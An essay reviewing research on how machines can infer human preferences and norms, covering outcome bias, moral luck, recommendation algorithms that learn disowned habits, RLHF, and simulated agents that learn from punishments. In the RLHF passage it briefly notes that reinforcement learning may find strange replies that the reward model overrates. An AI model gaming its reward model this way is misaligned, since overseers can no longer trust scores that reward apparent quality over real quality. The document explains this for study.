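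The funeral guests also respond after the act, but without a judge. Leibo and colleagues note that legal systems have what Hart called secondary rules, which are rules for making and changing other rules. A legislature can replace a speed limit, but no one can repeal the norm against phones at the coffin, which changes only when enough people start reacting differently. Formal decisions can still influence informal reactions. Leibo and colleagues cite evidence that legalising same-sex marriage itself shifted attitudes, which researchers could study because American states legalised it at different times.

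### Knowing how it turned out

People who judge an act afterwards, whether in court or in the family, know how it turned out, which nobody knew at the time. Baron and Hershey tested how this knowledge affects the way people judge a decision. They gave 20 students 15 descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man has had to give up work because of chest pain. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate.

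Students rated the same decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died. Across all matched pairs, a good outcome raised the rating by 0.70 points. Each student saw both versions, far apart in the questionnaire, but many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, so the true effect may be larger.

The researchers asked the last eight students whether they should have taken the outcome into account. One was unsure. The other seven said no, but they had given higher ratings to decisions that turned out well. Four students said they had ignored the outcome, but it had influenced all four.

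Twenty students is a very small sample, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people online and again found that outcomes affected the ratings. This time, each person was not shown both outcomes.

Baron and Hershey accept that it is often sensible to treat a patient's death as some evidence of a bad decision, because the physician may have known something that the students didn't. Similarly, an observer who knows only that a space shuttle exploded can reasonably suspect that somebody decided badly. To rule out the possibility of missing information, Baron and Hershey told the students that they had all the relevant information. In a later experiment with 29 people, they added that somebody else had performed the operation. The effect remained, and it extended to predictions of how competent the physician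 would be in future.

In another experiment, 111 students imagined a classmate choosing decks of cards for both of them, with each winning $20 if the card drawn was red. In one version, the classmate first picked from a deck of unknown composition and then switched to an ordinary one. Switching is a poor choice after a red card, which suggests that the unknown deck contains a lot of red, but a good choice after a black one. The students nevertheless judged the classmate more harshly when she had made the better decision, because her cards were black. When she won both times, 13 students became more willing to let her choose again and one became less willing. When she lost both times, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

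People even judge a decision by what would have happened if the person had chosen differently. On a scale from −30 to 30, they gave an average rating of 15.1 to a man who took a guaranteed $200 over an 80% chance of $300 when the gamble would have lost. The average was 9.3 when the gamble would have won, though he received $200 in both cases.

### What the chairman meant to do

The outcome of an act influences how people judge it afterwards, but they also have to decide what kind of act it was, particularly whether the person did it on purpose. This looks like a factual question they could settle before deciding whether to blame anyone.

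In *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language* (Knobe, 2003), 78 people in a Manhattan park read about a company chairman who hears that a new programme will increase profits. Half read that it would also harm the environment, and the other half read that it would help the environment. In both stories, the chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. He starts the programme, and the predicted side effect occurs.

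Of those who read about the harm, 82% said that he had harmed the environment intentionally, while 77% of those who read about the benefit said that he had not helped it intentionally. In a second experiment, 42 people were asked about a lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill, and whose order moves soldiers either into or out of enemy fire. This time, 77% said the harm was intentional and 70% said the benefit was not. *The Knobe Effect*, a later review, lists successful replications with other stories, cultures and age groups.

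Knobe suggests that blame explains the difference. On a scale from 0 to 6, people gave an average of 4.8 for blame when the side effect was bad and 1.4 for praise when it was good, and those who gave more praise or blame were also more likely to call the side effect intentional. If he is right, how people judge an act morally partly determines how they describe it, as well as the reverse. But a correlation doesn't establish this. People may also reasonably infer more about someone who ignores a warning than about someone who ignores a bonus, since we expect people to avoid doing harm but don't expect every business decision to improve the environment.

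The chairman's motives are the same in both stories. Inverse reinforcement learning applied to his decisions could correctly infer that he values profit and is indifferent to the environment. It would not reveal that other people treat his indifference as an outrage in one story and as barely worth mentioning in the other, because that information is in their reactions rather than his decisions.

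Knobe's experiments show that a system can't treat people's reports of what someone intended as neutral facts and add a moral judgement later. The experiments don't compare judgements before and after an act, since the chairman and the readers both know what the side effect will be.

### Wrongness, blame and punishment

The outcome also tends to matter more when people decide on a punishment than when they judge how wrong an act was. Suppose a woman puts sugar in a colleague's tea, believing it is poison. Most of us would say this was about as wrong as a real poisoning, but many would still give the real poisoner a longer sentence.

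*Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) compared how people's moral judgements depend on what an agent wanted, what she believed, whether she caused the harm, and what the consequences were. Judgements of whether an act was wrong or permissible depended mainly on the agent's mental states. Judgements of blame and punishment also depended on whether she had caused the harm. Questions about wrongness and blame therefore measure different things, which matters for any machine trained on people's approval and disapproval.

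Kneer and Machery (2019), in *No luck for moral luck*, suspected that much of the effect of outcomes on people's judgements comes from people seeing only one outcome. In their story, Anna leaves her two-year-old son standing beside the bath for five minutes while she answers the phone, and returns to find that he has drowned. Beth does the same and finds her son where she left him. Philosophers call cases like this moral luck, in which people seem to judge someone partly by things she could not control.

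The researchers first had 196 people each read about only one of the mothers. Another 95 people read about both and rated them side by side. The middle column of the table gives the effect of the outcome in the first group in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large.

| Judgement | Effect of the outcome when people saw one mother | People who rated both mothers the same |
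|---|---|---|
| How wrong it was | 0.44 | 89% |
| How blameworthy she was | 0.39 | 87% |
| How impermissible it was | 0.26 (not significant) | 96% |
| How much punishment she deserved | 0.79 | 64% |

When people could compare the two mothers, most no longer judged them differently because of the outcome, though more than a third still wanted different punishments. A story about a toymaker who doesn't test his paint produced the same pattern in 320 people. They rated the lucky and unlucky toymakers equally wrong in 89% of cases and equally blameworthy in 83%, but only 55% gave them equal punishments. This partly contradicts Cushman, because judgements of blame were similar to judgements of wrongness, while judgements of punishment differed from both.

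Of the 320 people, 81% also agreed with the general principle that two people who do the same thing in the same frame of mind act equally wrongly, whatever happens by chance, and 64% agreed that they deserve equal punishment. Some may have given equal ratings because treating two identical acts differently on the same page looks foolish, but their agreement with the principle suggests that most people reject the influence of luck on their judgements of wrongness when they notice it, though many of them don't reject it for punishment. The judgements of wrongness are therefore a fairly good example of people disowning a cause of their own judgements.

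When people see only one case, the outcome matters so much because of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. The bias makes an unlucky person look careless. In another experiment, with 566 people, those who read about Anna put the probability of an accident at 59% on average, and those who read about Beth put it at 47%. The two groups thought the mothers knew and believed about the same things, but those who read about Anna agreed more strongly that she *should* have believed an accident was likely.

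A drowning is some evidence that the situation was dangerous, so raising an estimate of the risk a little isn't irrational. But as Kneer and Machery point out, the law defines negligence by the risk at the time of the act, and Anna had no more warning than Beth. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, describe a broader process of "backwards inference", in which people infer what was in the agent's mind from the outcome. Kneer and Machery found signs of this only in judgements about what the mothers should have known, not about what they actually knew.

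In ordinary life, people almost always judge one case at a time. When they judge someone whose act caused harm, they rarely hear about another person who did the same thing and was luckier. A community can therefore enforce a harsher norm against the unlucky than most of its members would accept if they saw the cases together. A machine that learned only from these reactions would copy the harsher norm.

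Reactions to outcomes can still be predictable. If an observer knows that people punish careless parents more when a child dies, it can predict how they will treat Anna as soon as it knows what happened, before anyone reacts. Hart's toy car is different, because knowing every fact about the car and the park might still leave open whether the rule covers the car.

### Choosing with blame in mind

The family who put the camera at the back had learned from somebody else's mistake. People learn this way all the time, so they anticipate judgement and it shapes their choices before they act. Behaviour therefore contains more information about norms than one might expect, given that judgement comes after the act. Leibo and colleagues attribute the rapid change in attitudes to smoking in public partly to informal sanctions. A smoker who has been coughed at often enough eventually goes outside before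 anyone coughs. They also cite evidence that by the age of two or three, children react negatively to people who break norms, and that by six, some will give up something of their own to punish selfishness. By adulthood, most people have had a lot of practice at predicting what others will object to.

These predictions affect what a machine can infer. In Baron and Hershey's heart case, a patient can expect 10 more years, in pain, without an operation. With it, he has a 92% chance of about 15 good years, or 13.8 years on average. A physician who cares only about years of life should operate, and the relief of pain strengthens the case. But if the physician also dreads blame, and being blamed for a death would be as bad for him as the loss of 50 years of a patient's life, then the 8% risk of blame counts as a loss of 4 years. That is more than the 3.8 years the operation gains on average, so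 he advises against it.

A system with no feature for blame that watched the surgeon turn down such operations might conclude that he puts little value on extra years of life, or that he thinks chest pain is trivial. He values both, but his behaviour also reflects a bias in other people's judgement. He has correctly predicted that they will judge him by the outcome, and nobody is likely to blame him for a patient who goes on living in pain.

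It would help to see whether the physician advises operations more freely when no one will learn who gave the advice. That comparison could still miss some of the effect, because people who have been blamed for years may feel guilty even when no one finds out.

People can also be wrong about what others will object to. A family that expects glares may never film a funeral, even though the congregation would have welcomed it. If every family makes the same guess, nobody films and the congregation has nothing to react to, so to an observer it appears not to want cameras.

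People anticipate judgement best when an act is familiar and its consequences are foreseeable. The physician has seen how people treat colleagues whose patients die. The first family to film a funeral had no precedent as close. They could compare filming to taking photographs at weddings, which people generally like, or to phones ringing in church, which people generally hate, so they learned how others would judge them only after filming.

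## Algorithms that learn habits people disown

Recommendation algorithms are the largest working example of machines that learn what people want by watching them. A shop, film service or social network records what each person clicks on, trains an algorithm to predict the next click, and then shows people the items with the highest predicted chance of a click. Many clicks take little thought. Some come from habits that people would reject if they noticed them, as the manager in the hiring example might, and the algorithm learns these habits too.

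### The inversion problem

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical smart pantry that tracks what its owner eats and reorders it. It always restocks the milk, and it sometimes finds her a new food she likes. But she has a weakness for Doritos, which she manages by keeping only a few small bags in the house. The bags empty quickly, so the pantry orders larger ones, and then more of them, until she is eating far more than she wants to. This happens even though the company in the example only wants to sell a pantry that people will enjoy for years.

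The pantry predicts her eating very well, but its purpose was to learn her preferences. Kleinberg and colleagues call this an inversion problem. The algorithm's purpose depends on a mental state, such as a preference or a judgement, but the data contain only behaviour. They compare it to sonar, which records how long a sound takes to return when a submarine's commander wants to know how far away an object is. The commander can calculate the distance from the time because physics explains how temperature, pressure and salinity affect the speed of sound in water. Inferring her preferences from what she eats would require a similarly explicit account of how preferences lead to eating, because more data about her eating would only improve the predictions of it.

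Armstrong and Mindermann reached a similar conclusion by proving that behaviour fits any reward function unless we assume a particular planner. Kleinberg and colleagues openly make a normative assumption by defining "preferences" as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously. They accept that nobody can hope to measure true preferences.

The same problem affects algorithms that learn from experts. Developers usually train a program that reads X-rays on radiologists' diagnoses, because they rarely have a physical fact to check the diagnoses against. They want the program to learn the radiologist's expertise, but her diagnoses also reflect how tired she was. Studies suggest that radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning, yet as far as Kleinberg and colleagues know, developers typically don't collect data on how long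 the radiologist had been working. This is a clearer case than the Doritos, because hardly any radiologist would defend a diagnosis by saying she was tired when she made it.

### The crisps again

We first assumed that the woman chose her snack on each of the 100 evenings. Suppose instead that on 70 of them she came home tired and ate whatever was at the front of the cupboard, which was always crisps. On the other 30 evenings she stopped to think, and she had crisps 10 times and fruit 20 times. If we use only those 30 evenings, the odds of crisps over fruit are 10 to 20, or 0.5, and ln 0.5 is −0.69. Her estimated reward is now 0.69 higher for fruit than for crisps, whereas the original calculation put it 1.39 lower.

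The total is still 80 evenings of crisps and 20 of fruit. The result depends on how many evenings we treat as automatic, assuming that all of those went to crisps:

| Automatic evenings | Remaining evenings (crisps, fruit) | Inferred reward of crisps minus fruit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80, 20 | 1.39 |
| 40 | 40, 20 | 0.69 |
| 60 | 20, 20 | 0 |
| 70 | 10, 20 | −0.69 |

We can't tell from a list of snacks which row is right, but other evidence might help. If somebody moved the fruit to the front of the cupboard and she started eating fruit on her tired evenings, we could reasonably conclude that the position of the snacks had determined what she ate on those evenings.

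Even then, we would be assuming that the evenings when she stopped to think are the ones that reveal her values. Those evenings may be unusual. If she only thinks about snacks after reading an article about heart disease, we learn from the 30 evenings what she wants when she is worried, which may not be what she wants in general.

### A user who stays too long

Social media companies face the same difficulty when they try to infer from the length of a visit whether a user is enjoying it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a user who looks through a stream of posts or videos and whose decisions come from two systems. System 1 is impulsive. When an item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. System 2 thinks ahead. It decides whether to open the app and, when an item does not appeal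 to system 1, whether to stay. The model treats system 2's preferences as the user's real ones.

The model has four main quantities:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing in that time.
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 wants to continue.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, which the researchers call its "moreishness".

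A visit has two phases. At first the user is getting something out of it. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of v − W. Then system 2 has had enough, but the user can't leave until an item fails to appeal to system 1. This second phase lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs W. Adding the two phases gives:

expected length of visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

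expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected utility is negative, the user doesn't open the app.

Suppose v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9. With no moreishness (p = 0), she looks at 10 items on average and gets a utility of 10. The company could double the length of her visits by improving the content so that q rises to 0.95, which would also double her utility to 20. It could also double the length by raising p to about 0.91, but her utility would then fall to zero. A company that measures only the length of visits can't tell these two changes apart.

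In this example, 0.91 is also the most moreish the content can be before she stops coming. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if moreishness is the only thing a company can change, the level that produces the longest visits always leaves the user with a utility of zero. If the content became slightly more moreish, she would quit, and in the company's data one of its keenest users would seem to leave for no reason.

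Some moreishness can be good for the user if it comes with better content. Suppose the average value of an item, v, rises with its moreishness, p, so that v = 2 + 0.4p. The user's utility then rises from 10 to 11 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls, reaching zero at about 0.93. A rule against moreish content would therefore be as crude as a rule favouring long visits.

The model shows what could happen, but not how often it does. Some evidence suggests that people use social media more than is good for them. *Human bias in algorithm design*, by Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, cites an experiment in which researchers paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The users reported greater well-being and used Facebook 22% less afterwards. Morewedge and colleagues infer that part of the earlier use was habitual. That fits the idea of a user who stays too long, although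 the model doesn't include habits that build up or fade over time.

### Choosing films in a hurry

If people's automatic choices contain habits they would disown, an algorithm trained on quick choices should learn more of those habits than one trained on slow choices. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) tested this for one habit, favouring one's own group.

In the model, the probability that someone clicks on a post depends on how much they want to see it, u. If the post comes from another group, they click as if they wanted it only u × (1 − b), where b is a bias that is larger when people choose quickly. A woman who wants to see two posts equally, with u = 1 for both, has a 73% chance of clicking on the one from her own group. Her chance of clicking on the other is 71% with a small bias of 0.1 and 67% with a bias of 0.3. An algorithm that ranks posts by predicted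 clicks always puts her own group's post first, even when the gap is only two percentage points.

In the first experiment, 981 Americans each chose four films from a set of 42. Every film came with a recommendation from a stranger, whose randomly assigned name suggested a race and gender. The researchers gave some participants five minutes, told them this was not much time, and showed them a clock counting down in milliseconds. They gave the others 15 minutes and told them this was plenty. The rushed participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommendation came from their own group. Among the others, the difference was 1.4 points and was not statistically significant.

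The researchers then trained one algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried ones, and used both to rank films for people whose choices were not in the training data. The algorithm trained on rushed choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than the rest, compared with about one place for the other.

The second experiment, with 753 white men, did not reproduce the result for human choices. Own-group recommendations had non-significant advantages of 0.5 points among the rushed men and 0.8 points among the others. Yet the algorithms trained on these choices favoured the men's own group, by 3.3 places when trained on rushed choices and 1.9 places when trained on unhurried ones.

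Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages over many choices, which removes much of the noise that can hide a small bias. In a simulation, they show that a real bias is easier to detect in an algorithm's predictions than in the clicks themselves. But averaging doesn't separate a real bias from a pattern that arose by chance in the training data, since the algorithm would apply either one to everybody. The second experiment is good evidence that an algorithm can be clearly biased when its training data are not, but much weaker evidence that hurrying was the cause.

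In a third experiment, white men chose in a hurry from a list that was either in random order or ranked by an algorithm trained on rushed choices. Their preference for own-group recommendations was about 0.8 points with the random list and 4.3 points with the algorithm's list. People tend to start at the top, so a biased ranking produces more biased choices. If a company trained its next algorithm on those choices, that algorithm would learn a stronger preference than people showed with the random list.

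The first two experiments had conflicting results, so a larger one is needed. A trial registration, *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, 2025), describes two new experiments with 1,600 white men in each. The rushed participants have five minutes in one experiment and one minute in the other, because the researchers don't know how fast people have to choose before their choices become automatic. The registration, last updated in July 2025, lists no results.

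### Facebook in the United States and India

Agan and colleagues also audited two Facebook algorithms. News Feed ranks posts, which people scroll through quickly. People You May Know suggests new friends, and adding a friend is a bigger step. In a survey of 300 users, people reported putting more thought into adding friends than into reacting to posts, although the difference was a modest 0.22 standard deviations on a combined index.

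For the American audit, 662 Facebook users shared their screens in a video call. Research assistants recorded the order of the first 60 posts and each author's apparent race. The participants rated each post from 1 ("can skip") to 7 (definitely want to see it). Among posts that users wanted to see equally, those from people of the user's own race ranked 1.19 places higher. A post that the user wanted to see more by one standard deviation ranked 1.69 places higher. The difference by race was therefore about as large as the difference between posts whose ratings were 0.7 standard deviations apart.

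Users showed almost no preference for their own race in their ratings, but they did in their behaviour. About 100 participants also showed the researchers the last ten posts they had liked, reacted to or commented on, and 60% of these came from people of their own race. The figure was 51% for the first ten posts in the News Feed and 45% for the posts that users most wanted to see. One would expect this pattern if people's habits favour their own group, their considered wishes don't, and the algorithm has learned partly from the habits.

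The researchers checked friend suggestions for 436 of the participants and detected no bias towards the user's own race. The estimate slightly favoured people of other races, and the data ruled out an own-race advantage of more than 0.19 places.

They repeated the audit with 200 users in India, using religion instead of race. Posts from people of the user's own religion, Hindu or Muslim, were 1.11 places higher in the News Feed than equally wanted posts from the other group. In friend suggestions, the difference was about a fifth of a place and not significant. But the sample was too small to rule out an advantage of 0.84 places, so the Indian evidence that friend suggestions are unbiased is much weaker than the American evidence.

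The same News Feed bias appeared in two countries with different social divisions, so it is probably not a fluke. Its cause is less certain. Agan and colleagues acknowledge that comparing two products does not cleanly isolate automaticity, because the products differ in other ways and the researchers don't know Facebook's exact methods. For example, people may have more close friends within their own group. Even a very thoughtful user might comment more on a close friend's posts, and an algorithm could learn to rank close friends higher. The researchers found the same bias when they excluded posts from the user's family, but that doesn't rule out an effect of close friendship.

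The two comparisons also hold different things constant. Participants rated how much they wanted to see a post for the News Feed, but how familiar they were with the person for friend suggestions. Familiarity doesn't imply wanting contact, since someone may know a former colleague very well and not want to hear from him again.

This difference also weakens one of the researchers' replies to the objection that participants answered in ways that made them look unprejudiced. They argue that such a tendency should have affected the answers about friend suggestions too, but people have little reason to look unprejudiced when asked whether they know somebody. The researchers' other reply is better. None of the 50 participants they asked about the study's purpose mentioned race, and anyone trying to hide a preference across dozens of ratings would have needed to keep a running count.

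### What users said they wanted on Twitter

The findings differ for political content. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared what 806 Twitter users said they wanted to see with what Twitter's algorithm chose for them in February 2023. The researchers used a browser extension to collect the ten tweets the algorithm would have put at the top of each user's feed, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw all of these in random order and said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one.

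Overall, users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, so engagement was a tolerable guide to what they wanted from tweets in general. But they rated the algorithm's political tweets lower, by 0.18 standard deviations, and those tweets expressed much more anger than the political tweets in the chronological feed. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm's feed, so its political tweets may have held people's attention without giving them what they said they wanted.

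Milli and colleagues then simulated a third feed, made up of the ten tweets each user had said they most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, but most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the user's political opponents and tweets that attacked the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed.

Agan and colleagues found the reverse on Facebook, where users' stated wishes favoured their own group less than the algorithm did. Milli and colleagues suggest that political favouritism may be partly deliberate. If so, slowing people down would not remove it, because they endorse it. But their third feed could draw on only about 20 tweets per user, and people might welcome civil tweets from opponents if there were more of them to choose from.

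Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied the same platform, now called X, with a broader measure. They compared the values that 715 American users said they held, such as tradition and caring, with the values a language model found in the posts available to them. Posts from accounts the users followed matched their stated values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values the algorithm promoted correlated slightly negatively with their stated values, at −0.15.

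Epstein and colleagues think replies may be the reason. The posts that people liked or reposted fitted their stated values, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. People often reply to a post because it annoys them. According to code that Twitter published in 2023, its algorithm could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A user who replies to annoying posts may therefore be shown more of them. The researchers have not yet tested this explanation causally, and their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people.

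If they are right, automatic behaviour is only part of the problem. Writing a reply usually takes more thought than pressing a button, so a system that gave more weight to deliberate acts might do worse here. The user meant to reply, but the system wrongly treats her reply as a request for similar content.

A randomised experiment gives better evidence of what engagement ranking does. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that 'diversifying' social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes a study led by William Brady, in which 2,000 users of the social network Bluesky received one of three feeds over the eight weeks around the 2024 US election. The researchers built the feeds, so they knew how each one worked. Compared with a feed that showed the newest posts first, engagement ranking increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly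 80% after it. After the election, people enjoyed Bluesky more with a feed that reduced the influence of extreme users than with the engagement feed.

The engagement feed also led users to underestimate how inappropriate other people found toxic posts. An algorithm that learns from people's reactions can thus distort the evidence people use to judge what their community approves of.

### Are the stated wants real?

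One objection is that all of these comparisons rely on what people say. Morewedge and colleagues mention that Netflix users tend to fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream lowbrow ones. The list could reflect what they really want or the sort of person they would like to be.

Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2026), in *Frictions in News Consumption*, tested whether people would act on their stated preferences. They recruited more than 3,000 American Facebook users, who on average followed news pages that were more partisan and less reliable than the ones they said they wanted. The researchers gave some users a menu for following or unfollowing pages with one click. Without any new information or payment for making changes, 71% of them changed at least one page, and their selections moved closer to what they had said they wanted. The changes were still there four weeks later.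 Another group received information about the reliability of news pages but no menu, and this had no detectable effect on the pages they followed.

To test whether people were revising their lists of pages only because the researchers were watching, the experiment included a group who withdrew the researchers' access before making changes. Several weeks later, the researchers asked for access again and collected the changes. The results were similar to those of a group the researchers could observe throughout. At least for news pages, people seem to mean what they say they want, and they had failed to act on it partly because nobody had made it easy.

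Braghieri and colleagues' participants said that they had mostly come to follow their news pages passively, through suggestions from friends and from Facebook. The experiment therefore also casts doubt on the common assumption that following an account is a deliberate choice. Milli and colleagues make this assumption when they use follows as a baseline for measuring the algorithm's influence.

An opposing objection is that quick choices may show what people really want. A man who laughs at a joke before he has time to think probably reveals more about his sense of humour than his list of favourite comedians would. A woman who likes every photograph of her niece within half a second is not making a mistake. In their work on the inversion problem, Kleinberg and colleagues accept that automatic responses are usually helpful, and can be better than deliberate ones when people are well practised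 and the setting is predictable.

A designer therefore can't discard choices simply because they were fast. It would be more useful to know whether people reject a habit once they have seen it. Agan and colleagues come close to testing this, because their participants' ratings showed no preference for their own race. But they never showed participants the pattern in their own likes and comments and asked what they thought of it. Some might have been dismayed, while others might have said that they were mostly responding to cousins and old school friends and saw nothing wrong with it. Even if people do reject the habit, that doesn't settle whether a machine should follow what they think on reflection or how they behave.

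### Correcting for habits

Companies can't ask every user about every post, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking a small sample what they want, learning where their behaviour differs from it, and applying the correction to everyone else. For example, a survey might find that 50-year-old pantry owners deeply regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week, while 18-year-old athletes hardly mind. The pantry could then respond differently to the same empty bag in the two households.

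People might answer "do you want to see this?" fairly well even if they couldn't explain well why they clicked on it. But because people often can't explain their preferences, Morewedge and colleagues don't think stated preferences could replace behaviour entirely.

Agan and colleagues propose another method for companies that have no data on stated preferences. The company surveys users about how automatic each kind of behaviour is, then compares the more automatic kinds with the less automatic ones. Suppose users rate lingering on a post 8 out of 10 for automaticity and commenting 4. If posts from a user's own group have an advantage of 12 points in lingering and 8 points in commenting, a straight line through these figures gives an advantage of 4 points at zero automaticity, which would be the estimate of what people want when they deliberate fully.

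But the relationship may be curved, in which case the answer might be 0 or 7. The data can't show which, because they contain no fully deliberate behaviour. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that this step needs a mathematical model of automaticity, and they note that psychological theories rarely predict both the direction and the size of an effect. The replies on X raise another difficulty, because more deliberate behaviour can be a worse guide to what people want.

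Search engineers have already solved a small inversion problem of this kind. People are more likely to click on results near the top of the page, even when a lower one would answer their question better. Researchers measured this effect by tracking eye movements, and engineers used the findings to improve the rankings. They could do this because they knew where each result had appeared. The equivalent for the woman with the crisps would be a record of what was at the front of the cupboard.

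## Learning from approval and blame instead of choices

Suppose a town library records 1,000 visits. On two of them, the visitor eats a hot curry at the reading tables, which the library forbids. On two others, the visitor asks for the 1974 telephone directory, which is allowed but which almost nobody wants to read. A system that learns only from how often people do things can't distinguish the forbidden act from the unpopular one. If it assumes noisy rationality with β = 1, it assigns each act a reward about 6.2 lower than not doing it (the natural logarithm of 998 ÷ 2). A library robot with these rewards would avoid fetching the directory as strongly as it would avoid serving the curry.

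People's reactions help distinguish the two. Both times a visitor opened a curry, a librarian told him to put it away, but nobody objected to the directory. Those two rebukes are fair evidence that opening a curry is rare because people object to it. Recording another 10,000 visits would only give a better estimate of how rare each act is.

People can also judge things that they could not do themselves, or that nobody has done before. Someone who can't cook can still send back a bad soup. The congregation at the first funeral filmed on a phone had no settled view on filming until somebody did it. A developer can have a machine draft something new and ask people to judge the draft before anyone relies on it or acts on it in public.

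But objecting is also a behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies. A system that learns from rebukes must assume they express disapproval of the act, not the librarian's bad mood or dislike of the visitor. This assumption is easier to accept than the assumption that people's choices generally serve their values, but it can still be wrong.

### Comparing two answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one of the most common ways to train a chatbot on people's judgements. The developer starts with a language model that can already write fluent replies, gives it a request, and has it produce two replies, A and B. A person reads both and picks the better one. After many such comparisons, the developer trains a second neural network, called the reward model, which takes a request and a reply and outputs a single number, r. Training adjusts this network until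 its numbers fit people's picks as well as possible under the formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the two replies have equal rewards, the formula predicts that half of people will prefer A. If A's reward is higher by 1, the prediction is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, the prediction is 95%. This is the noisy rationality formula again, for two options with β = 1.

Suppose 75 out of 100 people prefer reply A to reply B. The gap between their rewards that best fits this result is ln 3, or about 1.10. If 75 out of 100 also prefer B to a third reply, C, then A's reward is about 2.20 higher than C's, and the formula predicts that 90% of people would prefer A to C, even though nobody has compared them. The reward model can also score replies that nobody has seen, because it is a network that takes text as input.

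In the last step, the language model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning program makes high-scoring replies more likely. Developers usually penalize the language model for moving too far from its original version, because the program may otherwise find strange replies that the reward model overrates.

RLHF avoids some of the trouble with habits. If the woman who eats crisps four evenings out of five had to compare two shopping lists, she might well pick the one with more fruit. But the reward model learns only which reply looks better to someone who has just read it.

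### Learning from other people's punishments

RLHF needs people to compare replies. A machine could instead learn from the judgements that communities constantly make unprompted. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) tried this in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, using simulated agents that learn from one another's punishments.

In one of their games, 16 agents live in a field of red, green and blue berries. They can eat berries or replant a patch in another colour. The larger a colour's share of the field, the faster it grows, so the agents do best if they settle on one colour. But planting takes time away from eating, and the agents disagree about the colour because half of them get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and half get twice as much from green. Each agent takes on the colour it last planted and may turn grey when it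 eats, so the others can see what it has been doing. Any agent can zap a nearby one with a beam that freezes it for 25 steps. A second zap soon afterwards costs the target 10 points.

Whenever one agent has another in range, the program records what the first agent saw and whether it zapped. A zap counts as disapproval, and no zap counts as approval. All the agents receive these records, and each uses them to train its own classifier, a network that predicts from a scene whether the group would punish. An agent gets a small bonus for zapping when its classifier's predicted probability of disapproval is at least 50%, and a penalty twice as large for zapping when the probability is lower. It also learns by trial and error to eat well and avoid zaps.

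Nobody gives the agents a rule. Their first zaps are more or less random, but if they happen to zap green planters a little less than the others, the classifiers pick up this difference and the bonuses enlarge it. Over 20 runs, groups with classifiers were more likely to settle on one colour than groups without them, and they earned more even after subtracting what they lost from being punished. Both zapped about the same number of times, so the improvement came from a change in who was zapped.

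In some runs, the group settled on blue, which no agent preferred. A field of red berries would have doubled the reward per berry for half the agents without reducing the reward for the others. The classifiers in a blue group could accurately predict what the group punished, but inferring the agents' preferences from those punishments would have given the wrong answer for every agent.

The agents also zapped rivals to get to a berry first, and Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that the early classifiers may have learned something as simple as that. They compare the zaps to car horns, which drivers use both to complain about bad driving and to warn each other of danger. People can usually tell which is meant from the context, but that context is missing from a database that stores only the honk.

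A norm that works well also reduces the number of violations a classifier can learn from. In a second game, about cleaning up pollution, the researchers let the classifiers learn throughout. The group's earnings rose quickly and then fell. The researchers aren't sure why, but one possible explanation they give is that once nobody commits an offence, the classifier gets no new examples of it and stops classifying it correctly, so the offence returns. They avoided this by stopping the classifiers' learning after a fixed time. That works in a game, but norms outside it change, and a classifier that stopped learning in 1970 would not classify smoking in restaurants as an offence.

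### Rules that protect nobody

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) used a similar world to study what agents learn from punishment. Agents earned 4 points for each berry, but the pink ones were poisonous. A hundred steps after eating one, the agent earned only 1 point for each further berry. By then it had eaten many other berries, so it was very hard to learn which one had caused the drop. Agents in a world without rules never learned to avoid the pink berries.

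In a second version, eating a pink berry was taboo and marked the agent with a colour that only the others could see. Punishing an unmarked agent lost the punisher 20 points, while punishing a marked one earned 15. The target lost 35 either way. This time the agents learned to avoid the poison, because the punishment came soon after they ate the berry, unlike the illness. Other agents' reactions can teach a learner about a harm whose cause it could not have learned from its own experience.

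The third version added the same taboo on a harmless berry. For a while in the middle of training, groups with both taboos earned more than groups with only the useful one, even though their agents also lost points for eating the harmless berry. The difference was significant in three of the ten periods tested, and in two after correcting for multiple tests.

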